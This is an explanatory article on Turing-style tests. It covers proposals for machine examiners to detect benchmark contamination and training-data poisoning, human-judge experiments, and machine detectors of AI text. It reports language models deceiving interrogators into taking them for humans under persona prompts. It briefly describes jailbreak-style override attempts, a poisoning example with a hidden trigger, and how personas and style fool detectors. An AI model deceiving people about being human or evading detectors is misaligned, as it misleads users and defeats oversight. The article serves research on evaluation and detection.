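# Turing-style tests with machine examiners: statistical design, data contamination and poisoning

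## The Turing test and the proposal to let machines do the questioning

The Turing test is a test of machine intelligence in which a person questions a machine in writing and tries to tell it apart from a human. Alan Turing (1950) proposed it in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too meaningless to discuss. In nearly every version since then, people have both asked the questions and given the verdict. Bernardo Gonçalves (2024), in *Passed the Turing Test*, proposed that a machine do both, following a statistical protocol to find out what an AI system can do. He suggested that such a test could cope with two problems in current AI evaluation: test questions that leak into a system's training, and training data that someone has tampered with.

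### Turing's game and his forecast

Turing began with a game played by three people. A man (A) and a woman (B) sit apart from an interrogator (C), who knows them only as X and Y and must decide which is which. C can question either of them, and the answers are typewritten so that C can't judge by tone of voice. The man tries to make C choose wrongly, while the woman tries to help C, probably by telling the truth. Typing that she is the real woman helps little, since the man can type the same.

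Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as in the game between the man and the woman. That wording makes the test a comparison of two error rates, and Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2025) score it that way in *A Rigorous Turing Test*, following the philosopher Jack Copeland. If interrogators decide wrongly in 40 of every 100 games between a man and a woman, a machine that misleads them in about 40 of 100 has done well.

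The *evaluee* is the AI system under test, and the *human witness* is the person who plays beside it for comparison. The *interrogator* chooses the questions, and the *judge* gives the verdict. Turing's C does both jobs, but later designs sometimes separate them. A *Turing-style test* is any test in which an examiner questions a system live and reaches a verdict based on its answers.

Turing also forecast that in about fifty years computers with a storage capacity of about 10^9 binary digits would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. An interrogator who is right 70 per cent of the time still does much better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The forecast sets no pass mark, although people have often mistaken it for a rule of the game. Temtsin and colleagues point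 out that the organisers of an event for the sixtieth anniversary of Turing's death treated it as a pass mark when they announced that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed. The five minutes are also part of the forecast, and Turing set no time limit for the game itself. He didn't specify a number of games either, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Turing Test* reasonably infers that decent evidence about a 70 per cent chance requires a fairly large number of them.

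### The jury of 1952

Turing revised his imitation game in a BBC radio discussion of January 1952 with the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, the mathematician Max Newman and the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson. In the published text, Turing and Braithwaite's *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952), a jury replaces the single interrogator and faces one contestant at a time. Each jury must judge "quite a number of times", and sometimes the contestant is a man. The machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

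The occasional real man is needed because each juror judges a single contestant. If every contestant were a machine, a juror could answer "machine" each time and score perfectly without reading a word. With real people mixed in, that answer is sometimes wrong. The three-player game avoids this problem because C knows that exactly one of the two players is a machine and has to pick which one.

The jury may ask anything, and the machine may use "all sorts of tricks" to seem more human, as the philosopher Diane Proudfoot recounts in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game*. Turing was much less optimistic on the radio than in print. He thought it would be at least 100 years before a machine stood any chance with no questions barred. The two forecasts are compatible, because fooling an average person some of the time in five minutes is far easier than passing an unrestricted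 examination.

In the broadcast, Turing asked that the jurors not be experts on machines. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) gives two reasons. Turing thought that people who can explain and predict a machine's behaviour are little inclined to see intelligence in it, so experts would be biased against the machine. Also, if ordinary people came to accept the machine, that would mark a change in public opinion, which was part of Turing's prediction. Neither reason applies when the examiner is a machine.

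Gonçalves thinks Turing did not mean anyone to run this experiment. Because Turing kept changing the players from one passage to the next, Gonçalves concludes that the game served as a thought experiment in an argument for machine intelligence. Temtsin and colleagues hold that nobody can trust or dismiss the test until someone plays it exactly as Turing described. Turing's paper gives some support to both views. He imagined using a number of interrogators, with "statistics compiled" on how often they were right, but put the idea aside because he was asking about imaginable computers, not the ones then in working order. He did not specify how many games to play, how long each should last, or how large a "considerable proportion" is, so anyone who runs the game has to decide.

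### Why fixed lists of questions came to look inadequate

AI developers mostly measure their systems with static benchmarks instead, which are fixed sets of questions with fixed answers. The tester runs the evaluee through the set and reports a score. Gonçalves gives the example of the Beyond the Imitation Game Benchmark (BIG-bench), a large collection of tasks for language models. The method is cheap and repeatable, and the scores are easy to compare because every system gets the same questions.

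A benchmark's questions stay the same while the systems change, and once published, they can end up in training data. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) names this problem, contamination, as one of three weaknesses of existing evaluations. The second is saturation, when the best systems all score near the ceiling and the benchmark can no longer separate them. The third is elicitation. A score depends partly on how the tester prompts the system, so a low score may reflect a clumsy prompt.

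*Contamination* means that test material, or a close copy of it, reaches the evaluee before or during the test, so that the score overstates its ability. For example, if a chemistry teacher reuses last year's exam after the class has found it online, marks go up even though the pupils know no more chemistry. This need not involve cheating, since a pupil may have worked through the old paper in good faith as revision.

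*Poisoning* is the deliberate insertion of data into a model's training set to change how the trained model behaves. For example, if an email filter learns from its users' reports, a spammer can open several hundred accounts and mark his own advertisements as wanted mail so that the filter learns to let them through. The filter may still sort everyone else's mail correctly, in which case a check of its overall accuracy won't reveal the poisoning.

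Contamination makes a benchmark score inaccurate, usually by raising it, while poisoning changes the system itself and may leave the score unchanged. A static benchmark will expose a poisoned system only if one of its questions triggers the altered behaviour, and an attacker who has read the benchmark can make sure that none does.

In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes at length, Turing granted that an elaborate enough machine could do very well on "any range of tests", but he denied that this would be adequate proof of intelligence. He said it would be recognizable because it would repeat the same sort of mistake, and no argument from outside could correct it. An examiner can discover this by asking a second question that depends on the first answer, which a fixed list of questions does not allow. Gonçalves adds, drawing on the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, that a machine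 working purely from memory would need storage that grows exponentially with the length of the conversation.

That is a good argument against a machine that only looks up answers, but a weaker one against a system that has memorised some of the material and can generalise over the rest. Contamination usually takes this mixed form. Live questioning does not solve the problem by itself, because an interrogator who asks well-known questions will get rehearsed answers, which will look impressive for the same reason that the benchmark score did. How much live questioning helps depends heavily on where the questions come from.

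### A machine in the examiner's chair

Gonçalves draws the old test and his new one side by side, using Turing's three letters for both. In the old test, C is an ordinary human who tries to identify the machine, A, with the help of another human, B. In the new one, A is an AI system, C is a machine that "rigorously evaluates the abilities of A", and B is a *data resource*, a body of material that C can use for its questions.

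The shared letters make the change look smaller than it is. Turing's B was a player who answered questions, and the game with a human in both parts supplied the error rate that a machine had to match. When a data resource that answers no questions takes B's place, there is no human performance to compare with, so Turing's only criterion for doing well is lost. The statistical protocol presumably has to set a new one, but Gonçalves does not spell out a protocol.

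He proposes drawing on the work of the AI researcher José Hernández-Orallo for adversarial testing without human players, and on that of Bradford and Wollowski for the statistics. In 1995, Bradford and Wollowski recast the Turing test as an interactive proof, in which a weaker party checks a stronger one's claims by asking random questions. This arrangement is meant to stop the evaluee from gaming its examiner.

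Gonçalves then suggests that such testing "could be a robust approach", making one claim about contamination and one about poisoning. The first is that C should be able to use retrieval and augmentation to produce "challenging new instances" during the test. The second is that C should "statistically cover the data domain at scale" and so be able to detect training vulnerabilities in the system under test.

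Retrieval here means fetching relevant material from the data resource, and augmentation means altering it to make something new. Suppose B holds physics problems with worked solutions. C picks a problem about two colliding carts, changes the masses, adds friction, works out the new answer and puts the question to A. If A has only memorised the published solution, it will give the old answer and fail. The first claim is plausible for cases like this one. It is harder to say how much a question must change before it is new in a sense that matters, because an evaluee that has seen a thousand cart problems may have learned the template without learning much physics.

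The second claim requires more. C would have to ask questions from every part of the subject, and enough of them that any region where tampering had spoiled A's behaviour would show up as a cluster of bad answers. With the email filter, C would send messages of every sort until some of the spammer's advertisements slipped through. This could work if the spoiled region is large, or if C has some idea where to look. But if the filter misbehaves only on messages that contain one odd phrase, C could send a vast number of ordinary messages and never find the fault.

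The "should" in both claims may state what Gonçalves expects a machine examiner to achieve, or what an examiner would have to achieve before anyone could call the test robust. The second reading fits the text better, since he presents the idea as a "research direction" and gives it only a few sentences at the end of an essay that is mostly about Turing. He gives no algorithm, reports no experiment and does not estimate how often a bad system might pass. He also does not say how C would choose its questions or how many it would need. *We are already living in one of the futures* (Arantes, 2025), an article for the Brazilian research agency FAPESP, reports him repeating that such methods would help with contamination and "adversarial manipulation", again without a procedure.

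The poisoning claim also departs from Turing, as Gonçalves's own later work shows. Turing regarded it as "a gross form of cheating" to arrange a machine's experiences so that they built it up into an intended form. Gonçalves infers that a machine engineered specifically to pass did not qualify for the test, because otherwise the examiner would be like a physicist who has to check for sabotage before running an experiment. The 2024 proposal makes checking for sabotage one of the examiner's duties. Turing could exclude rigged machines by stipulation because he was constructing an argument, but someone testing a commercial AI system has to find out whether it is rigged, which is much harder.

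### Spotting an imitator and measuring an ability

One of Turing's specimen questions asks the machine to add 34957 to 70764. It pauses for about thirty seconds and answers 105621, but the correct sum is 105721. Later in the paper, Turing explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose, because perfect arithmetic would give it away. The wrong answer therefore helps the machine in an imitation game, even though it would be marked wrong in an arithmetic test.

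Gonçalves's proposal combines two separate aims, detecting a machine that imitates a person and measuring what a machine can do. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a work on reinforcement learning and games, the Turing test directly checks only whether people think a computer behaves like a person. This is a poor guide to intelligence because people sometimes behave unintelligently, and because some intelligent behaviour, such as fast and faultless calculation, is inhuman. For example, a chess program could fail the imitation game by playing too well.

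Detection is still useful. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* (2024) treats the test as a powerful way to compare human and AI writing and to study deception by AI, whether or not it measures intelligence well. As a way to measure ability, though, comparison with humans is losing support. Hernández-Orallo and six co-authors argued in *Science* in August 2026 that evaluators should stop asking whether an AI system can imitate, match or replace a person. According to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), they would instead ask whether its strengths and weaknesses suit a given role, whether working with it empowers people, and whether its use benefits society.

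Gonçalves uses the hostile live questioning of the imitation game to test abilities. Turing gave a precedent for this when he remarked that examiners already play the game without player B. They use an oral examination, or *viva voce*, to discover whether a candidate really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". In his example, the candidate has written a sonnet that begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The examiner asks whether a spring day would do as well, and the candidate replies that it wouldn't scan. The examiner says that a winter's day would scan, and the candidate answers that nobody wants to be compared to one. Parrot-fashion learning is very close to what evaluators now call contamination, and Turing's remedy was to keep asking questions the candidate could not have prepared for.

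The change of aim, however, makes the judge's work harder. In an imitation game, the organisers know which player is the machine, so they can mark every verdict right or wrong immediately. The examiner in a *viva* has no such record and has to know whether the answer is good. A machine that invents a hard new question during a test also needs a reliable way to check the answer, even when the evaluee knows more about the subject than it does.

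## What happens when people are the judges

Human judges often fail to identify the machine in an imitation game, but the failure rate varies widely between experiments. In one, interrogators judged the machine, rather than the real person, to be the human in almost three games out of four. In another, all but one of the participants identified the machine.

### Jones and Bergen's three-player games

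The high figure comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026). Jones and Bergen ran two preregistered studies, meaning that they recorded their hypotheses in advance. They recruited 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, then 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as human witness.

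The interrogator saw a split screen with two chats, one with the human witness and one with the evaluee, and wrote the first message in each. No message could exceed 300 characters. The evaluee's replies arrived after a delay that depended on their length, so that instant answers would not give it away. After at most five minutes, the interrogator chose which of the two seemed human and gave a reason. A typical conversation had eight messages, about four questions and four answers.

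Three of the four evaluees were large language models, programs that learn to produce language from vast amounts of text: GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o from OpenAI and Llama-3.1-405B from Meta. The fourth was ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows handwritten rules. Jones and Bergen gave each language model written instructions, called a prompt, before the conversation started. In every prompt, they told the model that it was in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included recent news and details of the game. In the *persona prompt*, they also gave it a character to play, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang.

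An evaluee's *win rate* is the share of games in which the interrogator picks it as the human, and *interrogator accuracy* is the remaining share. An interrogator who guesses will produce a win rate of about 50 per cent.

| Evaluee | Undergraduates | Prolific workers | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
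| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

These win rates cover 1,023 games (the separate counts for the two groups add up to 1,021, a negligible difference). The study included ELIZA to check that the interrogators were trying. If they had all been guessing, ELIZA would have won half its games, but it won far fewer.

The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is strong, because its win rate was significantly above 50 per cent in both groups. The result for Llama is weaker. Jones and Bergen count its 45 per cent win rate among the undergraduates as a pass because it was not significantly below 50 per cent, but a small enough study could fail to detect a real difference.

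Jones and Bergen ran a third study with fifteen-minute games because five minutes may be too short to expose a machine. It included 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn, and used the same persona prompt. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, Llama 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only just statistically significant.

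Jones and Bergen conclude that the earlier result did not depend on time pressure. They changed the model as well as the time limit, so nobody can tell whether the longer conversations caused the fall from 73 to 59 per cent. The results for Llama and ELIZA allow a better comparison because both systems were tested under both limits. Among Prolific workers, Llama's win rate fell from 65 per cent in five-minute conversations to 56 per cent in fifteen-minute ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 per cent. Either drop could be due to chance, but both are what one would expect if extra time helped the interrogators a little, though not enough to beat Llama.

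### What the interrogators asked

Turing's specimen questions included a sum, a chess problem and a request for a sonnet. Jones and Bergen's interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent, asking about the witness's day or job, and in 50 per cent they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. In 19 per cent they simply asked whether the witness was human. (One game could count under several headings.)

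Interrogators were most accurate in games where they said something strange, such as a string of random letters, or tried to override the model's instructions with a jailbreak, such as an order to ignore everything it was told before. Few interrogators tried either. Questions about the weather or human experiences were among the least useful. Jones and Bergen suggest that models imitate such answers easily because their training data contains so much about experiences like falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face. If so, small talk has the same weakness as a published exam, because the model's training data already covers the questions.

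Typing nonsense wouldn't necessarily make someone a good interrogator. People who think of trying a jailbreak may be sharper in other ways, as Jones and Bergen acknowledge. The undergraduates asked more questions about logic and mathematics than the Prolific workers and were more accurate overall, but they also did better with almost every other strategy. Sharing a campus with the human witness may have helped them, since they could ask about the latest slang or where to have lunch. Researchers would have to assign strategies to interrogators at random to find out which questions work.

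Interrogators most often based their verdicts on linguistic style, such as a typo, and the flow of the conversation. They were right more often when they looked at how the witness handled questions, or noticed that the witness didn't know something any AI would know. Familiarity with chatbots gave no consistent advantage.

Relying on style hurt interrogators' accuracy more in Finland, where Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-player test of ChatGPT 5.2 in Finnish. They expected the model to fail because it would have seen much less Finnish than English in training, and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal written language. Their 36 participants gave a provisional verdict after each question and a final one at the end. Of the final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Guessing would produce a similar result, but with so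 few games, interrogators who could spot the model 60 per cent of the time would fairly often do no better.

In 23 of the provisional verdicts, participants took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human. They were right in 2, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. One judge asked what advice the players would give their ten-year-old selves. The human recommended buying Bitcoin at 18, but the judge took the model for the human because it had left out a comma and used a slangy verb form. According to Segersven and Henttonen, language had consistently been the best cue in earlier experiments where people imitated members of other social groups. It fails against a language model because the model is best at fluency, and the participants did not know how good it had become.

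Segersven and Henttonen scored each strategy from −1, if every verdict was wrong, to 1, if every verdict was right. Judgements based on language scored −0.35. Those based on the known or presumed limitations of language models scored 0.29, though from only 24 verdicts, and those based on a player's memories, feelings or tastes scored 0.14. The last figure may not contradict Jones and Bergen's finding that questions about human experience were nearly useless, because Jones and Bergen classified strategies by what the interrogator asked, whereas Segersven and Henttonen went mainly by what the judge relied on in the answer. A question about childhood can help a judge who reads the answer for its content but mislead one who looks only at its punctuation.

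### A persona chosen by trial

The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's win rate from 36 to 73 per cent. Jones and Bergen had tried five prompts and seven models in a smaller exploratory pilot study. The persona prompt did best, so they used it and the two best models in the main studies.

Choosing a prompt this way fits the system to the test, even though nobody retrains the model. Each prompt is a guess about what interrogators take to be human, and the pilot shows which guess suits the people and the format. A character who types brief, slangy remarks probably does well in a chat window with short messages, but might do badly by letter or with judges who expect full sentences. The system's result in the main test is genuine, but it partly measures how well the prompt has been matched to the interrogators' tastes.

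The combination that scores best in a selection round may also have been lucky. If all 35 combinations of five prompts and seven models would win half their games in the long run, and each played 25 games, the best would still typically win about 70 per cent. Jones and Bergen avoided this error by measuring the win rates in new games. The prompt later worked for GPT-5 as well, which OpenAI had not released when they chose it. The new win rates still reflect the fitting of the prompt to the test, though, because the interface and the sort of people playing stayed the same.

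Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some instructions, and that a language model with none would fail trivially by admitting that it is an AI. This is a fair defence of prompting in general, but their plain prompt already dealt with that problem. As Jones and Bergen recognise, the models without the persona lacked an idea of how to seem human, and the researchers supplied one through the persona.

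Whether that matters depends on the purpose of the test. The 73 per cent figure is more useful for judging the risk of fraud, because a fraudster would also try several prompts and keep the best. The 36 per cent figure is a better guide to what GPT-4.5 could do when merely told to pass for human.

Segersven and Henttonen tried to remove the researcher's influence from the prompt. They described the experiment to ChatGPT 5.2, asked it to write a prompt for the imitator and used the result, adding only an instruction about the length of each answer. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult between 18 and 35 who types quickly on a phone, forgets details and is sometimes sarcastic. This character is very similar to Jones and Bergen's. The experiment can't show whether ChatGPT 5.2 inferred what would be convincing or learned it from accounts of earlier Turing tests in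 its training data. The latter would be a mild case of contamination.

Long before language models, programmers used characters to excuse their programs' mistakes. Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, count PARRY among the early candidates for the Turing test. This 1970s program imitated a paranoid patient, so evasive or hostile answers were in character. The Loebner Prize, an annual Turing test contest that began in 1991, at first let each program keep to a single topic. The 1991 winner chose "whimsical conversation", in which an irrelevant reply can look like a joke. In 2014, the program Eugene Goostman convinced about a third of its judges that it was human by posing as a boy who could not be expected to know much or speak good English. The persona of a shy teenager who likes slang provides a milder form of the same excuse.

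Jones and Bergen argue that the three-player format limits such tricks, because a machine must seem more human than the real people beside it to win more than half its games, and it can't do this through superficial tricks alone. The argument works against an excuse like Goostman's, since an ordinary adult would usually look more convincing than an evasive child. It works less well when judges rely on style, because a machine that uses more slang and fewer commas will then beat a person who writes carefully. Jones and Bergen also gave the persona only to the machine, and they concede that the human witnesses might have done as well if they too had played an introverted 19-year-old.

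### Why Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result

In a paper revised in August 2026, Temtsin and colleagues describe testing GPT-4-Turbo with no time limit, following Turing's instructions as closely as they could. All but one participant correctly identified the machine. For comparison, they also ran Turing's game between a man and a woman. In their view, none of the studies that reported a pass had followed his instructions faithfully, and claims that language models can pass are unsupported.

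The choice of model could explain much of the difference. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is older than all three language models in Jones and Bergen's main studies, although the paper that tested it was revised in 2026. Jones and Bergen's interrogators correctly identified GPT-4o without a persona as the machine in 79 per cent of games, even though they had only five minutes.

Earlier two-player tests, in which a judge talks to one witness and says whether it is human, support the same conclusion. Jones and Bergen cite one in which people took GPT-4 with a persona for a human 54 per cent of the time. In another, which Wellyanto and colleagues summarise, judges took GPT-4 with its best prompt for a human in 49.7 per cent of games, and real people in 66 per cent. A judge who could compare the two would therefore have tended to choose the person. That gap is too small to explain why almost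 everyone identified GPT-4-Turbo as a machine, so something else probably contributed.

Prompting is an obvious possible explanation for differences between experiments' results. The persona prompt raised GPT-4.5's score by 37 percentage points, which is more than the difference between a clear failure and a tie. Experiments that use different prompts are in effect testing different systems, even when the model is the same.

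The effect of time is harder to assess. Temtsin and colleagues set no limit, but neither did Segersven and Henttonen, whose games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes and still ended in a near-perfect split. Those games contained few questions, however, because participants answered another player's questions while they asked their own. The median judge asked five. Jones and Bergen's interrogators asked about four in five minutes and eleven in fifteen, so judges in the long Finnish games asked about as many questions as interrogators in California asked in five minutes. Neither experiment shows how a recent model would fare over fifty questions.

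The rules and instructions differed too. In Finland, the model received the approximate length of the human's answer and matched it, which made length less useful as a clue. Segersven and Henttonen admit that this may have helped the model. Jones and Bergen offered no reward for a correct verdict, so their interrogators had little reason to try hard. They also gave no feedback between rounds, which limited what interrogators could learn.

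Money and familiarity do not guarantee that judges succeed, though. Wellyanto and colleagues used ten years of private messages to build a system that impersonated one of them, then asked that author's friends and colleagues to tell the two apart. The interrogators chose the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is consistent with guessing. But the rules confined the conversation to a set topic and discouraged questions such as what someone had given the author for a birthday, which might have let a friend identify the author with a single message.

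The older model and the prompt are the most likely main causes of the conflicting results, but no one can be sure because the experiments differ in several ways. Running Temtsin and colleagues' protocol on a recent model with a persona prompt would resolve much of this uncertainty. If interrogators still identified the model almost every time, the protocol would explain their success.

### Whether a machine should take over

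These experiments give some reason to replace the human interrogator with a program. People mostly asked questions that models answer well, and rarely tried the approaches associated with accurate verdicts, such as strange messages. A program could send such messages in every game without getting tired or drifting into small talk. But the evidence that they work is only correlational, and a developer who has read about them can train the next model to respond as a puzzled human would.

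The case against human judges in general is much weaker, because most of the participants were laypeople with a few minutes and no practice. Jones and Bergen propose testing experts in AI or psychology, offering incentives and letting people learn from feedback. Doing better than an undergraduate after four questions would not show that a machine could beat a trained examiner.

For some purposes, human judges are also part of what the test measures. Jones and Bergen point out that an evaluee wins by matching the interrogator's idea of a human or by not fitting their idea of an AI. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because they thought no AI would be so rude. A company that wants to know whether customers will mistake its chatbot for a person has to use customers as judges, including those with odd ideas about AI. A website that wants to remove automated accounts needs only accurate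 verdicts, whether from a person or a program.

Gonçalves wants his machine examiner to measure ability, but a win rate evidently reveals little about what a system can do. GPT-4o without a persona did no better than ELIZA, although it can write working programs and ELIZA can only rearrange its user's sentences. People who fail to spot a chatbot may also still be good at marking its answers to physics questions.

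Researchers have begun to use machines as judges. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models in which every participant was both judge and respondent, and models sometimes passed for human. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) reuses 557 pairs of Jones and Bergen's conversations to test whether language models can identify the human. This allows a direct comparison with the original interrogators, but the machine judge can't ask its own questions and must rely on the transcript, even if the interrogator only made small talk.

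## Machine judges, and how verdicts can be corrupted

A machine judge that asks no questions receives a finished answer or transcript and returns a verdict, usually the label "human" or "machine" and sometimes a probability. The judge is either a trained classifier, which learns from examples of known origin, or a general language model, which receives the text with a written instruction, often without having seen any labelled examples.

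### Classifiers trained on labelled answers

Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine judges in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (*Nature Human Behaviour*). They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems, then ran 72,191 tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 machine judges. The manuscript version, *Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, describes the methods.

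The three language tasks were writing a caption for a picture, naming a word associated with another word, and holding a conversation. The three vision tasks were naming the main colour of a picture, listing three things in it, and looking around it (the machines predicted where a person's eyes would go). A judge saw one answer or conversation at a time and decided whether it came from a human or a machine. Half the answers came from people.

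| Task | People, on human answers | People, on machine answers | Classifier, on human answers | Classifier, on machine answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions | 67% | 46% | 72% | 83% |
| Word association | 58% | 47% | 97% | 91% |
| Conversation | 66% | 47% | 65% | 67% |
| Objects | 53% | 63% | 90% | 72% |
| Gaze | 63% | 50% | 79% | 80% |

The table shows how often each kind of judge was right. A judge who called everything human would score 100 per cent on human answers and 0 on machine answers, so the fairest summary is the average of the two. People averaged between 53 and 58 per cent, barely better than guessing. The classifiers averaged 66 per cent on conversation, between 77 and 81 per cent on captions, objects and gaze, and 94 per cent on word association. In the sixth task, naming a colour, people did better than the classifier.

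The classifiers are simple. For the language tasks, a language model first turns each answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that puts texts with similar wording or meaning close together. A *support vector machine* then finds the boundary that best separates the human answers from the machine answers. Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier on part of the data and tested it on the rest, rotating the parts to test it on all of the data. The caption classifier worked from the wording alone, without the pictures, so it couldn't detect that a caption was wrong. It still did far better than people who could see the picture.

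The 94 per cent for word association is probably too high. Some evaluees answered with a word close to the cue in their own embedding, and the classifiers judged answers by the same kind of distance. A classifier that used the embedding of one evaluee, Word2Vec, recognised Word2Vec's answers almost perfectly, because it measured the same distance that had produced them. Zhang and colleagues saw the problem and pooled the results of three classifiers with different embeddings. Pooling reduces the advantage but doesn't remove it, since the matched cases still count towards the total.

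The classifiers had also learned from far more labelled answers than the human judges, most of whom received no feedback. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave some people feedback on a few practice trials and retrained the classifiers on equally few examples, 40 for captions and 16 for conversation. People then outperformed the classifiers on captions and colours, roughly matched them on conversation, and did worse on word association, objects and gaze. Much of the machine judge's advantage on language therefore comes from practice, which is easy to give a program but not a person. Practice might help people too, but the small amount they received made no statistically significant difference.

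People and classifiers also disagreed about which systems were convincing. Human judges found Blenderbot, a chatbot from Meta, the hardest to detect. When two copies of it talked to each other, people labelled the speakers human 67 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when both speakers were human. The classifier detected Blenderbot most easily. It was given only single sentences, whereas people read the conversation, so Blenderbot may combine believable conversation with a recognisable way of building sentences. A ranking of systems by how human they seem can therefore reverse when the judge changes.

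Zhang and colleagues report that skill at imitation hardly correlated with conventional performance scores. Their evidence comes from a handful of captioning systems, which they compared using BLEU and CIDEr, two standard measures of how closely a caption matches captions written by people. GIT had a higher captioning score than BLIP, but BLIP was the better imitator. The finding fits the distinction between spotting an imitator and measuring an ability, but one task is too little evidence to extend it to other areas, such as mathematics.

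### Systems the classifier has not met

Rotating the data tests a classifier on new answers, but these still come from the systems it was trained on. A website or examiner will also encounter newly released systems. Zhang and colleagues simulated this in two ways. They trained a classifier on human answers and those of one AI system, then tested it on the other systems. They also trained it on all the systems except one, then tested it on that one.

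Accuracy fell in both cases, and fell further when the classifier had learned from only one system. The classifiers still did better than people on captions and word association, but slightly worse on conversation, where they had only one sentence to go on. They evidently learn features that AI systems share as well as the habits of particular systems. It is uncertain how much accuracy they would keep against a model several generations newer, because the systems in the experiment were mostly close contemporaries.

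GPTZero, a commercial detector of statistical patterns typical of language models, failed in a similar way in *Inverse Turing Bench*, where the judge has to pick the human from a pair of Jones and Bergen's conversations. It was right for 89 per cent of the pairs when it was given only the witnesses' words, whereas the original interrogators had been right for 55 per cent. But its accuracy fell to 59 per cent when the machine was ELIZA, which almost any reader can see is a machine. ELIZA doesn't choose words by probability as a language model does, so its text lacks the patterns that GPTZero detects.

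The 89 per cent also depends on the format. GPTZero gave each conversation in a pair a probability of being human, and the researchers counted the higher one as its choice. When it had to label each conversation separately, as a moderator judging one suspicious account must, it was right only 77 per cent of the time. Comparing a pair is easier because it requires no cutoff between human and machine. If GPTZero gives the human a 40 per cent chance of being human and the machine 20 per cent, it picks the right conversation from the pair, but it would label both as machines if it judged them separately.

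DetectGPT, an older detector, did even worse. It makes small changes to a text and measures how much each change lowers the text's probability, on the theory that a language model's wording sits near a local peak of probability. *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans* cites work in which a small language model used as a scorer reached 90 per cent accuracy on GPT-4's writing. But on the short, slangy messages of *Inverse Turing Bench*, DetectGPT with a small scoring model was right for 46 per cent of the pairs, about the same as guessing, so a detector's accuracy on essays is a poor guide to its accuracy on chat.

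### Asking a language model for its opinion

General language models were poor judges at first. In *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 read 500 transcripts of earlier two-player Turing tests and decided whether each witness was human. GPT-3.5 was right 31 per cent of the time and GPT-4 36 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for the people who had questioned the witnesses live. GPT-4 judged only 35 per cent of the real people to be human, but it judged the most successful GPT-4 witness to be human 71 per cent of the time. Both models identified ELIZA as a machine every time.

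GPT-4's accuracy of 36 per cent was worse than chance, so its verdicts must have reflected a real difference between people and machines, but in reverse. Swapping every verdict would have given an accuracy of 64 per cent. A tester can discover such a reversal only by trying the judge on cases with known answers. When GPT-4 read a sample of 50 transcripts one after another, with its earlier verdicts still in view and no feedback, its accuracy rose to 58 per cent. Seeing many cases may have given it more information about the witnesses as a group.

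The same work introduced the *displaced* Turing test, in which a person judges a transcript of somebody else's interrogation. The 109 students who served as displaced judges were right 49 per cent of the time. They judged the best GPT-4 witness to be human in 78 per cent of cases and the real people in 58 per cent. Their accuracy was lower than the original interrogators' 65 per cent probably in part because they could not ask follow-up questions, but they were also a different sort of participant, so the size of that effect can't be determined. They recognised people and ELIZA about as well as the interrogators did. The loss was concentrated on the GPT witnesses, where one would expect a good follow-up question to matter most.

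By 2026 the best language models were much better at this. On *Inverse Turing Bench*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 judged 78 per cent of the pairs correctly and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 76 per cent, both without any labelled examples. A 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 48 per cent on the same pairs, so the improvement doesn't come only from the easier format. Allowing Opus to reason at length before answering made almost no difference. The researchers also trained DistilBERT, a small and far less capable language model from 2019, on hundreds of labelled pairs from the benchmark, and it matched Opus at 78 per cent.

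The new judges have the same weakness as people, however. Jones and Bergen's persona prompt took away most of their advantage.

| Judge | All pairs | Evaluee without persona | Evaluee with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 96% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76% | 93% | 58% |
| Original interrogators | 55% | 69% | 40% |

GPTZero's accuracy hardly changed. A persona alters what the evaluee claims to be and how casually it writes, and a reader who judges by meaning will notice both. But the persona doesn't seem to change the finer statistical pattern of word choice. GPTZero and the language models therefore fail on different evaluees, which is a good reason to combine them, but the researchers leave that experiment to future work.

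The comparison makes the machine judges look somewhat better than they are, because Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are newer than the models being tested and may have seen similar output from them during training. The interrogators in these games were also trying to expose a machine, so the transcripts probably contain more clues than an ordinary conversation would. Longer conversations did not reliably make the judges more accurate.

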